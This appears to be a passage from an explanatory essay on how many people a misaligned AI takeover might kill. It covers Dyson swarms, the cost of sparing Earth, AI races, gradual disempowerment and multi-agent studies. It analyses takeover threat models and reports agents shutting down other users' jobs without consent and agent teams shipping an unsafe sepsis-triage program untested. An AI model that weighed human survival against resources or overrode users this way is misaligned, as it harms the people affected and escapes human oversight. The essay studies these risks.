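Bennett and colleagues replied that waiting for space to cool gains nothing. In their view, the scarce resource is negentropy, which measures how far something is from complete disorder. One bit of negentropy can be used to erase one bit of memory at any temperature. For example, an engine running between two equal blocks of metal, one at 400 kelvins and the other at 100, could power a machine that erases bits and dumps the resulting entropy into the cooler block, until both blocks were at 250 kelvins. The number of bits the machine can erase depends only on the blocks' starting temperatures and how much heat they can hold, not on the temperature of deep space.

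On this view, waiting is worthwhile only after a civilization has taken over all the matter it can reach and brought it to a single temperature. A patient civilization should avoid letting heat escape into space, because it can't get that heat back. The argument is convincing on the physics, provided that the civilization can build nearly perfect engines. It also counts against simply shading the Earth, because a warm planet under a cold sky is a source of negentropy, which an AI would waste by letting the oceans cool in the dark. A more efficient AI would run engines on the heat as it left, but people would freeze either way.

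Neither view is very reassuring for people. An aestivating AI would have little reason to darken the Sun, because burning hydrogen turns only about 0.07% of a star's mass into energy, but it would still gather raw materials before going to sleep. If Bennett and colleagues are right, an AI wouldn't go to sleep at all. They also find that the cooling of space gives a civilization another reason to take over as much of the universe as it can, including its inert parts.

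### Computers that erase almost nothing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, and a computer can avoid most erasures. It could save every intermediate result, copy out the answer, and then run all its steps backward until its memory returned to its starting state. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes such reversible computing as the only way around the limit.

The computer would still use energy to erase its errors, and Bennett and colleagues point out that it would also lose energy to something like friction. Taking twice as long over each step halves the loss to friction but leaves more time for errors to occur, so total energy use is lowest at some intermediate speed.

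Cold would make the errors rarer. A memory cell keeps its bit behind an energy barrier, and the chance that heat knocks the bit over the barrier falls steeply as the temperature drops. If the barrier is 20 times kT, the chance is about two in a billion on each thermal jolt. Halving the temperature lowers it to about four in a billion billion. But doubling the height of the barrier has the same effect, and an AI could do that without changing the climate.

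Reversible computing therefore weakens the case for a cold planet. A computer that gives off very little heat could sit in a well-insulated box, where a refrigerator could keep it cold using very little energy. An AI with chips like today's would also gain little from the cold, because its computers would waste energy in other ways. Cooling the Earth would save the most for an AI whose computers were close to the Landauer limit but still erased many bits, and that had energy to save and could wait thousands of years. Such an AI is possible, but this is a much narrower case than an AI that simply wants more power plants.

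### What a Dyson swarm would do to the Earth

An AI might also take the Earth's sunlight to use for something else. A Dyson swarm that collected all of the light would give off the energy as heat after using it. People often overlook this heat and assume, as Soares does, that the Earth would freeze.

Wright's *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains that a Dyson swarm can't store a star's output for long without destroying itself. The swarm must radiate all of that energy as heat unless it sends some away in another form, such as a radio beam. If a complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit radiated the heat evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive as much energy as before, but as infrared instead of visible light.

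The Earth would absorb nearly all of this infrared, whereas it reflects about 30% of sunlight. But much of the infrared would warm the upper air instead of the ground, so greenhouse gases would warm the surface much less than they do now. A simple estimate that includes both effects gives an average surface temperature of about 5 °C, ten degrees colder than now. Ice would also stop reinforcing the cold, because it absorbs infrared well. People could stand outdoors in much of the world, but it would be permanently dark, and plants couldn't grow because infrared from warm machines is too weak to drive photosynthesis.

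The Earth would be colder if the swarm sent its heat elsewhere, such as by pointing its radiators away from the plane in which the planets orbit. But because the heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, even a little incoming heat would keep the Earth far from absolute zero. By the same estimate, half the normal energy would give −39 °C, a tenth would give −117 °C, and a hundredth would give −185 °C, or 88 kelvins. To get the Earth close to 35 kelvins, the swarm would have to let through much less than one part in 4,000 of the normal energy.

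A small swarm could be worse for the Earth than a complete one. A thin ring of collectors could sit halfway between the Sun and the Earth, in the plane of the Earth's orbit, and be just wide enough to hide the Sun from us. It would block all our sunlight while collecting only about 0.5% of the Sun's output. It would radiate that energy in every direction, so the Earth would receive less than a hundredth of its usual energy and eventually freeze almost completely. A ring along Mercury's orbit would be much less dangerous, because that orbit is tilted 7 degrees from the Earth's and the ring would pass in front of the Sun only briefly, twice a year.

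If the swarm lay beyond the Earth's orbit, the Earth would overheat, because it would receive infrared from the collectors as well as normal sunlight. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports a finding from Peters (2025), *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, that a complete sphere of solar cells outside our orbit would warm the Earth by 140 degrees. That much warming would kill every plant despite the sunlight.

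Peters also looked for a design people could live with, and proposed a partial sphere a little over twice as far from the Sun as the Earth is. According to pv magazine, it would cover 22% of the sky at that distance. It would collect 4% of the Sun's power, warm the Earth by less than 3 degrees, and use nearly twice the mass of the Moon in silicon.

An AI choosing where to put its swarm would have to weigh efficiency against materials. Collectors farther from the Sun are colder, so they can do more computing with the same light, but catching that light takes many more collectors. Wright finds that the computing done by a complete swarm grows only as the fourth root of its area. Doubling the material adds about 20% more computing, while getting ten times the computing requires a swarm that is ten times colder and uses 10,000 times as much material. An AI with limited material should therefore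 build a small, hot swarm close to the Sun. This suggests that Earth would become dark and chilly rather than fall to near absolute zero.

The Earth might not be completely dark. Wright calculates that if the collectors moved in random orbits, the best arrangement for computing would let roughly a seventh of the sunlight through, about as much as reaches the ground on an overcast day. An AI could also deliberately leave a gap for the Earth, since less than a billionth of the Sun's light falls on it.

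## Whether an AI would pay the small cost of sparing humanity

An AI that used all the Sun's light could spare the Earth's share at very little cost. The light spreads over a sphere whose radius is the distance from the Sun to the Earth, d = 150 million kilometers. The Earth blocks a disk of that sphere with the planet's own radius, R = 6,370 kilometers. The share of sunlight that lands on it is

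πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)² = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or a little under half a billionth.

The sunlight that the Earth receives is the least the AI would lose. If it simply left a hole in its Dyson swarm, it would lose much more, because the Sun is far wider than the Earth, and a hole that left the whole Sun visible from the Earth would have to be wide too. In a swarm halfway between them, the hole would be about 700,000 kilometers across and let through more than five millionths of the Sun's light, some 12,000 times what the Earth receives. The AI could recover most of the difference by putting extra collectors farther out, around the beam that reaches the Earth.

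Keeping people alive without the Earth would take even less light. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts from food. Crops turn only about 1% of the light they receive into food, so growing it would take roughly 80 trillion watts of light, about a two-thousandth of what the Earth now receives.

### The price of a delay

The light of one star would hardly matter to an AI that wanted to settle other galaxies. The main loss from sparing people would be time, which matters because the universe's accelerating expansion keeps moving distant galaxies out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that a signal leaving the Earth now could reach only the galaxies currently within 16.5 billion light-years, about 20 billion in all. Each year, the radius of that region shrinks by about one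 light-year and its volume by about one part in 5 billion, and roughly three galaxies become permanently unreachable.

Slower spacecraft would reach far fewer galaxies, but a year's delay would reduce that number by about the same proportion as for faster ones. Even a million-year delay would reduce it by only about 0.02%. Ord's figures are based on the assumption that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating. If it doesn't, a delay would probably put fewer galaxies out of reach.

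In his reply to Soares under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. On Ord's figures, a billionth equals a delay of five years and a trillionth about two days. Christiano thought that keeping the Earth livable would probably slow an AI by "more like a month than a year." In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt says that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A month's delay would lose the AI one part in 60 billion of its resources.

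Is a month realistic? Suppose the AI sets aside a share x of its industry for people, and the rest keeps doubling every T years. The rest then needs

T × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − x))

years to make up the loss. Binder's doubling time for an economy run by robots was 1.2 years. At that speed, setting aside 1% of industry costs the AI 6 days, and setting aside 5% costs it about a month. Once industry had grown a hundredfold, 5% of it would supply 100 trillion watts, roughly what it would take to grow everyone's food under lamps. At that point its waste heat would be warming the planet about as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide does, so people would still have time to move indoors. The estimate of a month is therefore believable for shelters, although the AI would also have to get eight billion people into them.

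Greenblatt distinguishes three things that an AI might save, and the price falls from each to the next:

| What the AI saves | What it has to do | Likely cost, as a share of everything it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth, still habitable | Move heavy industry into space early, with a delay of probably less than a year | Less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| People in shelters | Build the shelters and wait while people move in, probably for less than a month | Less than 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
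| Digital copies of people | Scan their brains before they die | About 10⁻¹², perhaps less |

The first row is the least certain. If leaving the Earth alone made the next three doublings of industry take twice as long, the AI would be delayed by 3.6 years, but it would still lose less than a billionth of the resources it could reach. As for the copies in the last row, Greenblatt counts a copy as a survivor if the person agreed to the copying, or would have agreed after thinking it over, though many people would say that person had died.

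An AI that spared humanity would incur nearly all of its losses at the start. Ord estimates that between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars are within reach, so the AI would lose at least ten billion times less by giving people a whole star later than by waiting a month now.

### The billionaire's 77 dollars

Yudkowsky replied to people who think the solar system is too large for an AI to bother with our sunlight with an analogy about Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who had about $170 billion at the time. The Earth's share of sunlight corresponds to $77 of that fortune. Arnault won't give you $77 just because he has $170 billion. He could spend $77 on a cookie, but Yudkowsky points out that this depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Even if Arnault gave $77 to one random cause after another, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible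 causes than that.

The analogy is a good answer to anyone who relies on the size of the solar system alone. But a large fortune matters once its owner wants something. After the fire at Notre-Dame in 2019, Arnault's family and company pledged 200 million euros to rebuild it, and few people who love the cathedral could have given that much. Christiano's answer to Soares relies on the same point. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend much more than that on all sorts of things, such as helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods that hardly anyone believes in. If an AI's wishes were similarly varied, one of them might well lead it to use the resources needed for human survival.

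### Is a slight wish likely?

Christiano thinks an AI might have a slight wish to spare people, mainly because humans have a similar wish to protect weaker creatures. He thinks people would collectively give well over a millionth of their resources to do so, at least a thousand times the share an AI would need to give. He also argues that training would be unlikely to remove a preference for kindness that takes almost no resources to satisfy. Developers train AIs to imitate people, most of whom are at least a little kind, and reward the AIs for seeming kind.

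Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a peculiar history that AIs don't share. Our ancestors traded favors, lived mostly among relatives and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. Christiano replies that if so many different things made humans kinder, kindness is probably not a fluke, and other minds may have their own reasons for it. He is more convinced by the counterargument that evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very intelligent, whereas developers will keep training AIs as they become more capable. If kindness ever lowered an AI's score, training could eventually remove it.

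Soares's view that even a tiny bit of caring is almost as hard to produce as full alignment seems too strong if it covers any concern at all for people. In the comments on his post, he accepted that an AI might well care slightly about "something kinda like humans". He expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he counts as killing us. Much of his disagreement with Christiano is therefore about what a slightly caring AI would care about.

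*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, sets out this view in more detail. They write that an AI that behaves well 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% good, since it may behave well for reasons that no longer apply once it has more options. They also argue that a real preference for preserving people would mix with the AI's other preferences. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to change humanity in some ways.

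They list other ways an AI's care for people could go wrong. An AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or copy their brains into a simulated world where the first person to master the controls would become a permanent dictator. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. They offer these as illustrations and don't predict any particular one. Another page, *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, argues that being interesting to an AI, or valuable as a relic, would also be horrible.

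These examples are better evidence that people would live badly than that they would all die, since people stuck with the values of the 2020s, for example, would still be alive. Christiano also points out that most people try something else when the person they're trying to help hates what they're doing. An AI with even a slight wish to help could ask people what they wanted, and nearly all of them would say they didn't want to die.

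An AI could also want the human species to survive without caring about the people now alive. It could then prevent extinction by keeping a few thousand humans, as a zoo keeps a rare animal, while almost everyone else died.

### A slight wish and a slight share

An AI that cared slightly about people wouldn't necessarily spend a slight share of its resources on them, though Greenblatt and Christiano often speak as if it would. A reader who replied to Greenblatt's post imagined an AI that loses 1 point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it can use. It would lose as many points by killing 8 billion people as by losing 8 million stars. The reader thought such an AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing people.

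On Ord's figures, an AI that cared only slightly about people wouldn't slow down for long to spare them. A month's delay puts at least 12 billion stars out of reach, or about one and a half for every person alive. An AI that valued each person at a thousandth of a star would give up about 8 million stars to save everyone, so it would wait less than half an hour.

Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of caring, in which an AI would give up a billionth of whatever it has, however much that is. He thinks this kind is fairly natural. Most people would refuse to kill everyone on an inhabited planet in order to gain a galaxy, without first asking how many stars the galaxy contained. A commenter on Soares's post similarly suggested that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. Such an AI wouldn't seek to create humans, but it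 would avoid harming the ones it found.

He concedes that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to favor the existing arrangement. So the form of an AI's concern for people matters as well as its strength. An AI that rules out killing could spare everyone, while one that judges outcomes by adding up their value might kill everyone even though it valued each life.

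An AI with the right kind of wish to spare people might still not do so if it is impatient or racing other AIs. It might also never get around to it, much as companies rarely do favors unrelated to their business, even when the favors would cost almost nothing. Greenblatt thinks a superintelligence would probably handle small tasks better than companies do. He also notes that very impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because they care less about what they would gain in the long run.

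### What comparative advantage proves

Even if an AI had no wish to spare humanity, people might still hope to survive by trading with it. The law of comparative advantage, a theorem in economics, seems to support this hope, because it shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example with hamburgers and cat videos. You need 10,000 joules of energy to make either one. The AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If you make a video and trade it for two hamburgers, you get them for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000. The AI gets a video for the 10 joules it spent on the hamburgers, instead of 20. Both of you save energy, even though the AI is at least 500 times as efficient as you at both jobs.

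But the theorem compares trading only with not trading, and leaves out the possibility that the AI takes your energy. The AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules you spent on one. So although it would prefer trading with you to ignoring you, it would much prefer to take your energy.

In the next part of the example, you make a hundred videos on the last day of the universe. The example's conclusion is that the AI would try to seize your energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of success, but this ignores what the AI would lose if a failed robbery ended the trade. The day's trading saves it 1,000 joules, enough for 50 videos, while a successful robbery would bring it enough energy for 50,000 videos. It should therefore try if its chance of success is better than one in a thousand. An AI that already controls the world would be almost certain to succeed.

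The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can earn enough to live on. Suppose that after trucks arrive, a horse's work is worth $2 a day and its hay costs $5. The work still has value, but the owner loses $3 a day by keeping the horse, and so sells it for slaughter. Yudkowsky uses horses to make this point, and adds that Europeans did not always find it more profitable to trade with Native Americans than to take their land. The two groups did trade a great deal, especially in furs, but the settlers still took most of the land.

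Keeping people alive would likewise take a lot of energy that the AI could use for other things. Feeding one person takes about 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels could turn that sunlight into 2,000 watts of electricity, enough to run a hundred computers that each used as little power as a human brain. A person would have to be worth more to the AI than all hundred computers, which is hard to imagine except perhaps in the first years, while robots were scarce.

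### Payment from somewhere else

Someone else, most straightforwardly aliens, might pay the AI to keep people alive. An AI spreading through the universe might eventually meet aliens who cared about the people it had displaced, and it could prepare by keeping some of them to trade. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save scans of people's brains and sell them. But storing scans is easier than housing people, so this incentive favors keeping scans over keeping anyone alive. If no buyer came, nobody would have a reason to run the scans.

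The AI's reward for sparing humanity might also come from civilizations it could never meet. If humans in another universe or branch of history succeeded in aligning their AI, they might use some of their resources for whatever a misaligned AI wants, on condition that it spares the people in its own universe. The two sides couldn't communicate, so each would have to predict what the other would do. Philosophers call this acausal trade. Soares argues in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that people who hope for such deals misunderstand the decision theory behind them and imagine that agents who reason this way will be friendly. Even a civilization willing to make such deals could use its resources for many other things, and it isn't clear why it would use them to save us.

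The AI might also doubt that its surroundings are real. A civilization with a friendly AI could run simulations in which a misaligned AI seems to have taken over a world, and could reward the AIs that spare their humans. A real misaligned AI might then be unable to tell whether it was in one. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces this idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007. Bostrom later called the idea "anthropic capture".

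An AI might spare humanity even if it thought it was very unlikely to be in a simulation whose makers would reward mercy. Suppose it put the chance at one in a million and the reward at a thousandth of a universe. The expected reward would be a billionth of a universe, about 60 times what it would lose from a month's delay. The argument fails if the AI can tell whether it is in a simulation, if it doesn't care about anything outside the world it sees, or if it thinks other simulators are just as likely to reward the opposite. Nobody knows how a superintelligence would judge these matters, but it would lose so little by sparing people that even a slight doubt could change its decision.

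### The estimates

Several people have given numerical estimates for these questions, but the estimates are judgments, with no experiments or record of past cases to support them. Greenblatt calls his own notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

He estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, about 50% of people will die on average, and there is a 25% chance that everyone will. He begins with industrial expansion:

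- He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from its own preferences or from outside incentives.
- He gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. That leaves 85% × 80%, or about a 70% chance that people survive the expansion because of it.
- He then raises this to 75%, because the AI might have a much stronger motive (he gives that a 30% chance) or might not want to expand quickly.

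In the remaining 25% of cases, the expansion kills a large share of humanity. That 25% includes the 15% of cases in which he thinks everyone dies. Averaged over all cases, the expansion kills about 30% of people.

He then adds the other causes of death. An AI that actively wanted to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition, adds a 4% chance of extinction. The struggle for power adds about 5%, and kills about a quarter of people on average if the expansion doesn't kill everyone. The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. If they were independent, the total would be about 22%, because some of the cases would overlap. In the 75% of cases without extinction, he expects 35% of people to die, which raises the expected share of people killed from 25% to about 50%.

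In comments on Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33% likely. He later lowered the chance of more than 99% dying to perhaps 20%.

The result depends heavily on Greenblatt's figure of 85%. He guesses that about 60% of his confidence in it comes from trade with outsiders and 40% from the AI's own kindness. The reader who imagined the AI with the points gives no more than a 10% to 15% chance that an AI would care even a little, and thinks most of that comes from the prospect of meeting aliens. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 12.5% and keeping his 20% lowers the chance that a small motive saves people from about 70% to 10%, even if he and the reader agree on how much the AI would give up by sparing humanity.

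In 2023, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, close to Greenblatt's estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI would kill everyone, though they don't claim certainty. They compare the title of their book to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. Nobody would stop to add that a brilliant doctor might save the friend.

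John Clark Levin also expects many more deaths than Greenblatt does, about 89% of people on average if AI takes over. He gives several reasons:

- People wouldn't sit still while the oceans boiled. They would fight, and the AI would either lose early or exterminate them to remove the threat.
- Hospitals, power grids and armies hold deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly.
- An AI able to kill half of humanity could probably kill all of it, so outcomes in between are unlikely. Levin compares this with fatal airliner crashes, about half of which kill everyone on board, while few kill around half.
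- AIs that defy people today often seem confused or deliberately malicious, so a future one might not calmly weigh lives against galaxies.

The third reason is persuasive for industrial expansion, because an AI willing to build shelters for four billion people would have little reason to leave out the other four billion. It is less persuasive for the struggle for power, since wars and pandemics often kill some people and spare the rest. The last reason is a fair warning against relying too much on any calculation of what an AI would lose by sparing people, though an AI confused enough to ignore its own interests would also find it harder to take over the world.

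Levin's 89% may also depend on how he defines takeover. Across all futures, with or without a takeover, he gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If half of humanity dies on average in the second group, the average death toll across the first two groups is (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or 89%. He therefore seems to count a future as a takeover only if more than 1% of people die in it. If a tenth of his 63% were takeovers that killed hardly anyone, his average would fall to about 76%.

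## Harm from several AIs competing

People could die even if every AI in control would rather spare them. If several misaligned AIs took over together, any that paused to protect the human habitat would lose resources to those that kept building. An AI that ruled alone would lose only about one part in 60 billion of its resources by waiting a month, because no other AI would take what it left.

### A race between two AIs

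Suppose two AIs have industries of equal size that double every month, the slower end of Binder's range for solar panels. They will eventually divide everything within reach in proportion to the size of their industries. Each AI counts owning all of it as 100 points and human survival as 1 point. People survive only if both AIs pause for a month, because either industry could ruin the Earth by itself. If only one pauses, its rival ends up twice as large and gets two-thirds of everything.

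| | B waits | B keeps building |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 51, B gets 51, people live | A gets 33, B gets 67, people die |
| A keeps building | A gets 67, B gets 33, people die | A gets 50, B gets 50, people die |

If B waits, A gets 67 points by building and 51 by waiting. If B builds, A gets 50 by building and 33 by waiting. Whatever B does, A does better by building, and the same is true of B. So both build and everyone dies, although each AI would have scored higher if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

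On the same scale, an AI that ruled alone would wait if it valued human survival at more than about two billionths of a point. To wait in the race, it would have to value human survival at almost 17 points, ten billion times as much, and also trust its rival to wait.

The loss is smaller if industry grows more slowly. With Binder's doubling time of 1.2 years for the whole economy, an AI that paused alone for a month would end up with 48.8% of everything instead of 50%. That loss is still about 700 million times what it would lose by pausing for a month if it ruled alone. The example also assumes that the AIs divide the universe peacefully. If the larger one could win a war, even a slight lead might decide who got everything.

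Christiano ranks conflict between AIs above pure indifference as a cause of human death. In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argued that moving a couple of days faster hardly changes how much AIs can get in total but can give one AI a much larger share. An AI at war might also seize people's resources because it needed those resources to win. Soares replied that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If Soares is right, the winner would soon rule alone and could spare whoever was left at little loss to itself.

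The more AIs there are, the less likely it is that all of them will wait. If twenty AIs each had an independent 95% chance of waiting, the chance that all of them waited would be 36%. Greenblatt points out in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that if even some of the AIs want to expand fast, the expansion will happen unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them. He adds that having many rogue AIs makes it more likely that one of them would benefit from killing a lot of people, for example with a pandemic.

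### Losing influence without a takeover

People might also give up control to AIs little by little, without any AI seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could end in extinction even if AI improves steadily and no AI plots against anyone. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Markets and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people's work. Pay for work makes up about 60% of the US economy's output, and consumer spending about 70%.
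2. AI learns to do the work better and more cheaply. Companies and governments that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't.
3. People earn less and so have less to spend, which gives companies less reason to make what they want. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.
4. Companies that gain from the change use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.
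5. AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until people can't afford what they need to live.

Past regimes could treat people terribly, but because they ran on human labor, they tended to collapse if they failed to meet people's basic needs. An economy that ran on AI labor wouldn't have this limit. The early stages might also seem good for people. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before AI can do everything.

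Disempowerment can be relative, meaning people get richer while their share of the economy shrinks, or absolute, meaning they can't meet their needs. Relative disempowerment can become absolute because some resources, such as land, don't grow with the economy. Suppose people's share of all income falls to 0.1%, but the economy is 10,000 times as large as today's. They could buy ten times as many manufactured goods as the whole world now produces. But if they could afford only 0.1% of the land, they could feed about 1% of today's population by present methods, since crops now occupy about a tenth of the land. They could grow food under lamps instead, but they would have to outbid AIs for the electricity.

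In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo offers a reason why people might accept each step. He defines autonomy as the ability to survive and carry out your plans even when others act against you. He writes that free trade made Americans richer but moved so much manufacturing abroad that even US military supply chains came to depend on China. The lost autonomy was harder to measure than the gain in wealth.

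Most of Ngo's examples aren't about AI, but one fits the last step of the argument well. A group can lower its income tax by becoming self-sufficient, but this doesn't lower a tax on the value of its land. The group owes as much as a business on the same site would, so it has to keep earning money to stay there. If AIs drove up the price of land and taxes rose with it, even farmers who grew all their own food could lose their farms.

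Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse, and for describing a society that slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He points out that people also react to what they expect. Customers who wrongly believe a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, expecting very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before such AI exists, and that conflict could slow, redirect or reverse AI's spread.

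Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect economic power to gradually weaken it. Jedlička's criticism is strongest for the early steps, when companies and armies still need people. A strike works only as long as the employer can't replace the strikers, so people would have to resist before AIs did most of the work.

### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a more detailed story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies start using software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that don't fall behind. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction, materials and utilities, begin to trade mainly with each other. Eventually they can build almost anything without buying from anyone outside their network, which Critch calls the production web. They retire their human workers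 on generous terms and sell people many cheap goods.

The companies then switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. They are hard to sue because competition law mostly addresses harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time people are sure that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and, least plausibly, oxygen, until nobody can live.

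Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves and keep up, but the ending is always the same. In the bank version, countries that regulate loosely attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than one person's. Likewise, fixing or shutting down a single AI might achieve little if competitors took over its role.

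Critics ask why this would happen if each company's AI did what its shareholders wanted. Shareholders need to eat, so an AI that worked for them should put as much effort into securing food as into building factories. Critch answers that a board might at first meet its AI chief executive regularly to correct its decisions, then find that the meetings made the company too slow and tell the AI to carry on without them. Every board might wish that the others would resume their meetings, but a company that did so alone would fall behind.

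This explains how owners could lose track of their companies, but not why nobody would respond to a famine. If food ran short, its price would rise, and a company could make money by growing more. The story therefore works only if people have lost their wealth as well as control of the companies, or the companies no longer respect what people own.

### Kind AIs and their descendants

In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025), LessWrong forum writer Raemon considers a scenario that goes much better than this, in which superintelligent AIs are somewhat kind, good defenses stop any one of them from seizing power, and they set the Earth aside as a protected zone. Raemon guesses that most biological humans would still be gone within 10 to 80 years. Some might survive only as digital copies, perhaps without having freely chosen it.

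The reasoning is that AIs can easily copy themselves, and at least one will try to take as many resources as it can. Its copies will do the same and end up with more than the other AIs. Once they have used up the rest of the solar system, the Earth will be one of the few things left to take. AIs may also think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, so many generations of copies would fit in a year.

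Raemon illustrates the temptation with *Factorio*, a video game in which a stranded player builds factories on an alien planet. Raemon tried not to harm the native creatures, but the only oil fields in sight lay in the middle of their colony, and finding another took a long time. When natives later began attacking an iron mine, destroying their small camp looked like an easy and even merciful solution.

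There is good reason to expect kindness to last longer than this. Once the AIs' industry was a billion times the size of today's, growing everyone's food under lamps would take only five billionths of its power. Kind AIs could then feed people and still grow almost exactly as fast as grabby ones. The greater danger would be a grabby AI that took the Earth by force. Raemon thinks superintelligences probably would agree to prevent such things, but might have to do so within about a year, before those that cared lost their majority. Raemon is very unsure about all of this.

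### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Two studies from late 2026 tested how well present AI agents work in groups. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, created 77 scenarios in which several people's requests competed for a shared resource. In some runs a single agent, the coordinator, served everybody. In others each person had a separate agent, and the agents could usually send each other messages. The researchers tested up to five models in each of four settings:

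- **A computing budget.** Between 4 and 16 researchers shared a budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result and the team 30%. Without messages, the team managed only 7%.
- **A queue of software changes.** Four users wanted their changes merged before a deadline. The Opus 5 coordinator achieved 92% of the best possible value and the team 81%.
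- **A fully booked clinic.** Urgent patients needed appointments, and the agents had to rebook the patients they displaced. Opus 5 succeeded in 84% of cases as a coordinator and about 70% as a team.
- **Group orders and bookings.** One user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met it about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed in different ways. In the computing task, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. The GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall. Ruthlessness toward other users can therefore raise the group's total, so a high total doesn't prove that everyone is safe.

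Simple changes often helped. In the clinic, telling the Opus 5 team to book urgent patients the same day and to act on whatever the agents heard raised its success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's. Opus 5 teams also did better in the clinic when they couldn't message each other. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that groups of nine agents using a model called Sol completed an average of 7.25 out of 8 jobs when each agent was given a different number, up from 6. When all nine were given the same number, the average fell to about 5. Another model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever numbers it received.

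The agents in the other study shared a goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) followed up a finding from *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models and about 30 runs for each arrangement. One task was to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No agent could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

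With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. The second task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. On that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

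The researchers traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for those three behaviors. The explanation worked less well for the news task. Letting agents chat as a group or review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

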